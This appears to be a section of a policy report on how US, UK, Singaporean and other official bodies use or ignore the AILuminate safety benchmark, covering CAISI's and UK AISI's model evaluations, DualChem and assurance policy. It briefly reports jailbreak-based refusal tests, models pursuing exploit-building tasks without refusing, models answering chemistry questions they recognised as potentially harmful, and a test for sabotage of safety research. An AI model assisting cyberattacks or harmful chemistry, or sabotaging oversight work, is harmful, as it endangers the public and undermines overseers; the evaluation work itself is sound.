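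MLCommons could try to qualify as an external evaluator instead of waiting for the AI Office to name its benchmark. It has tested many developers' models, but it would have to show expertise in a systemic risk such as cyber offence. The Code also requires that an evaluator have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This could be harder to prove, because Google and Microsoft both back MLCommons' assurance programme and have staff in the group that designed AILuminate.

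## Government AI institutes and standards bodies

The British and American government institutes that test AI models write most of their own safety tests and use public tests from universities and companies to measure capability. Neither of two evaluations they published in July 2026 lists MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark among its tests. Singapore has closer ties to the benchmark, because a foundation owned by one of its state agencies is MLCommons' partner and helped design it.

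A government's choice of tests could influence developers even if no law requires them. A company that expects an official institute to run a certain test on its next model has good reason to run that test first, and perhaps to report the result.

### How the US centre tested GLM-5.2

The US centre is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it published the evaluations described here. It is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate. The new name fits an executive order of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

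CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026 and describes each test in an appendix. CAISI built eight of the 12 benchmarks itself.

| What CAISI measured | Benchmark | Who built it | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack skills | ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon researchers | Public |
| Cyberattack skills | CTF-Archive | CAISI, from challenges on an Arizona State University platform | Public |
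| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | OpenAI | Public |
| Software engineering | PortBench | CAISI | Private |
| Science | FrontierScience | OpenAI | Public |
| Science | GPQA | New York University researchers | Public |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025 and PUMaC 2024 | CAISI, from competition problems | Public |
| Resistance to hijacking of agents | HijackEval | CAISI | Private |
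| Refusal of malicious cyber requests | Cyber safeguards | CAISI | Private |
| Refusal of sensitive biology questions | Biology safeguards | CAISI | Private |

All four outside benchmarks measure capability. CAISI wrote the three security and safeguards benchmarks itself and keeps them private, though they include publicly known attacks. Z.ai had reported no results of its own in either area.

The cyber safeguards test has much the same format as AILuminate. CAISI sends the model 30 clearly malicious requests, one at a time, and language models grade the replies. It then repeats the requests with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. CAISI wrote this small single-prompt refusal test itself instead of using an existing one. AILuminate could not have replaced it, because none of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories is devoted to cyberattacks, but AILuminate's weapons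 category might have added something to the biology test.

The results also show that testing whether a model refuses in a single reply can reveal little about how it behaves as an agent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. But CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, in which a model builds an attack on a piece of software over many steps. It never refused, although each task allowed up to 300 messages.

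CAISI has reason to keep some tests private, because training on public questions can inflate a model's score. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found it 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 19 points behind on the private PortBench. Such training could explain part of the wider gap on PortBench, though PortBench may simply be a harder test for GLM-5.2. MLCommons also hides its official prompts to keep models from being trained on them.

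CAISI has also used hidden questions that belong to other organizations. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 used nine benchmarks, including the semi-private question set of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. A 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models used 19 benchmarks, and NIST describes some of the private ones as joint work with academic institutions and other federal agencies. CAISI is therefore unlikely to have left out AILuminate because its questions are secret.

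The centre's scope is a better explanation. Under its mandate, it evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Of AILuminate's categories, only indiscriminate weapons clearly belongs on that list. Others, such as defamation, hate and bad financial advice, fall outside the centre's mandate, though they may matter a great deal to a company buying a chatbot.

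### Comparing models that took different tests

AILuminate makes models comparable by giving all of them the same compulsory prompts. CAISI uses statistics instead. Its method is the simplest form of item response theory, in which the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI uses a formula that estimates a model's chance of completing a task by comparing the model's ability with the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model with even odds on a task would rise to a success rate of about 91%. CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, which lets it compare models that took partly different tests or estimate a model's score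 on a benchmark it only partly completed.

This is a practical alternative to one fixed test for measuring capability. It would work less well for safety, because the formula assumes that a single ability explains every result, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that safety benchmarks measure several abilities.

### What the UK institute uses

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and shared most results only with government and the developers, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute could therefore have used AILuminate without this appearing in its publications.

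One recent evaluation is public in some detail. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) describe two tests:

- ExploitBench, the public Carnegie Mellon test, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, which the most capable models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws.
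- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

The institutes point out that the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

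ExploitBench is a useful comparison for AILuminate because it has been adopted much more widely than one might expect of a recent university project. Two governments have run it, and Anthropic names it in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It covered a risk that governments care about, was openly accessible, and had questions hard enough to separate the best models from the rest, though it had no consortium of developers behind it and no grading scheme for buyers.

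Even on a common test, GLM-5.2's scores differed between reports. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. A difference in setup or ordinary variation between runs could explain the gap, which is too small to change the ranking of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but would matter on a scale with sharp grade boundaries.

UK AISI writes its own tests for other risks, including two that AILuminate does not cover. Souly and colleagues checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. In June 2026 UK AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech.

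CAISI and UK AISI share software more than they share a list of tests. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing toolkit, and also used Inspect to run its agents. In June, UK AISI began releasing other parts of its evaluation software. An institute could run MLCommons' AILuminate practice prompts in Inspect with little extra work, which might help MLCommons get its benchmark adopted. But MLCommons bans publishing practice results, which makes the benchmark awkward for an institute that wants to issue a public report.

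### DualChem, a test made with one company

The US centre has also developed a benchmark, DualChem, with a single company, Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services. Scale built the test, and the centre and other government experts advised on its scope and question types. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the benchmark as the first result of a research agreement that Scale and the centre signed in February 2025.

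DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, such as how to make, purify or check a substance. Chemists wrote them so that the same question could come from a student with a failed experiment or from someone planning harm. Many have no obviously right response, since a refusal would let down the student. AILuminate's prompts, by contrast, are meant to draw out replies that break a written standard.

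Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model got about 67%. Help from a language model raised the scores of people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry from about 32% to about 48%. The benchmark measures capability, so a high score could mean that a model is useful to chemistry students and also concern a security agency.

More worryingly, the models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Recognising the risk was only weakly linked to refusing, and the models' ratings of how serious a scenario was agreed only weakly with those of experts. A model could therefore do well on a test of plainly harmful requests and still give useful help with an ambiguous one.

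DualChem appeared 20 months after the agreement, and a government's help in designing a test doesn't oblige any developer to run it. But DualChem does show that the centre will work with an outside organisation when the subject fits its mandate. NIST also lists an agreement with OpenMined, which is at most an indirect link to MLCommons. OpenMined is the non-profit whose software kept MLCommons' unreleased prompts hidden from Google during the August test of Gemini.

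NIST's written guidance is mainly about how to test. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft on automated benchmarks for language models that stresses transparency, validity and reproducibility. A newer draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves what a person can do. NIST has also set up a consortium with six task groups on measuring AI. Such guidance could improve every benchmark, including AILuminate, without favouring any.

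PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If developers or other governments come to doubt its results, tests from an outside consortium such as MLCommons would be more useful as a second opinion, although MLCommons has its own ties to developers.

### Singapore and India

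Singapore offers the clearest case of official involvement in AILuminate. In May 2024, before the first version came out, MLCommons signed a memorandum of intent with the AI Verify Foundation to develop common safety tests for generative AI. The foundation is a non-profit wholly owned by IMDA, the state agency responsible for Singapore's communications and media sector. AI Verify agreed to develop compatible testing tools that would inform version 1.0, and the partners were also building a toolkit for benchmarking and red-teaming.

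A state-owned body publicly committed itself to the project and did some of the work, which is stronger involvement than a government employee's name on a paper. MLCommons credits the partnership and the National University of Singapore with progress on the Chinese-language test.

The memorandum sets out what two organisations intended to build and does not require anyone in Singapore to use the benchmark. The foundation's chair, Ong Chen Hui, used the memorandum to invite more partners to join. IMDA's testing guidance would show whether it recommends AILuminate to companies. The Chinese-language test is also of little use to Singaporean buyers so far, because its results were still anonymous in May 2026.

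MLCommons modelled a second partnership on this one. In May 2025, MLCommons and Nasscom, India's main technology trade association, announced plans for Hindi-language benchmarks specific to India. Nasscom can promote a test to its members, some of which build or buy chatbots, but it isn't a regulator and can't require them to take it. A year later, MLCommons had apparently not published any results in Hindi.

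Local partners help a global test cover insults, crimes and laws that matter in Mumbai or Singapore, which prompts written for American users may miss. However, each new language version starts without comparable grades and adds another test for developers to take.

### A catalogue entry and a possible standard

AILuminate also appears in the OECD's public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted. According to the entry's disclaimer, the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". The entry describes what AILuminate tests and how it grades, and the OECD invites users to suggest changes.

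The page also has a section where organisations can describe how they have used the tool, but it is empty for AILuminate. The catalogue therefore contains no example of the benchmark's adoption, though this is only weak evidence of low use because companies gain little by filling in the form.

A formal international standard would have much more influence, since contracts and regulations can cite it directly. ISO and IEC, which publish the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, have a separate series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes work on benchmarking generative AI. This series is the most natural way for AILuminate to become part of a formal standard. However, MLCommons's announcements of its two Asian partnerships do not mention the series or give any evidence that MLCommons is involved in it.

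Such a standard could help AILuminate without naming it. ISO and IEC are more likely to describe what a good benchmark needs, such as documented prompts, tested graders and a stated margin of error, than to specify a particular benchmark. A standard that specified AILuminate would soon be out of date, because MLCommons changes the marking scheme and reference systems between versions. It would also give official status to a test that only one organisation can run. Under a more general standard, MLCommons could claim that AILuminate complies, but rival organisations could claim the same for their benchmarks, and a developer could choose whichever gave it the best result.

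### Policies that rely on assessors

Some governments are putting more effort into deciding who checks AI systems than into choosing which tests to use. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a market of independent firms that check whether AI systems are trustworthy. The department counted more than 524 companies in the wider assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought this figure could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to the use of AI. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the wider market.

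The roadmap is partly an industrial policy, which may explain why the department prefers services to a standard test. The department values third parties for providing "bespoke, high-quality services" to firms that lack the skills themselves. Like a test written for one product, a bespoke assessment fits the buyer's needs better, but its results are harder to compare with others.

In June 2026 the UK government followed the roadmap with a consortium on AI assurance. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the government's partner is BCS, the British professional body for computing, and the consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow. An assurance firm could still use AILuminate as one of its tools, and KPMG, which backs MLCommons' assurance programme, would be an obvious candidate.

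The White House has also chosen assessors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page accord. Mascellino describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
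2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

None of the four layers specifies a benchmark, and the accord is voluntary. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump himself described it as "morally binding".

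Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a large gap by not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for assessors, but the objection is sound, and it applies to the tests as much as to the assessors. If one auditor checks OpenAI's controls with jailbreaks and another checks Google's by reading its procedures, both reports could be honest, but a customer couldn't tell which company's models were safer.

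If every auditor also ran the same short test and published the result, customers would have at least one figure to compare. At least four of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI) have people in the group that designed AILuminate, a test of this kind. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could agree on a shared test at those meetings. The current AILuminate would be a poor choice for the cyber and alignment risks that the accord emphasises, but the companies could pick another test or ask MLCommons to build one.

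Official requirements could also name a benchmark without buyers or researchers knowing. In August 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the US government had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only selected companies would know the details.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies in the accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will set the standards that its auditors check, and may hire the auditors a month before it has settled those standards.
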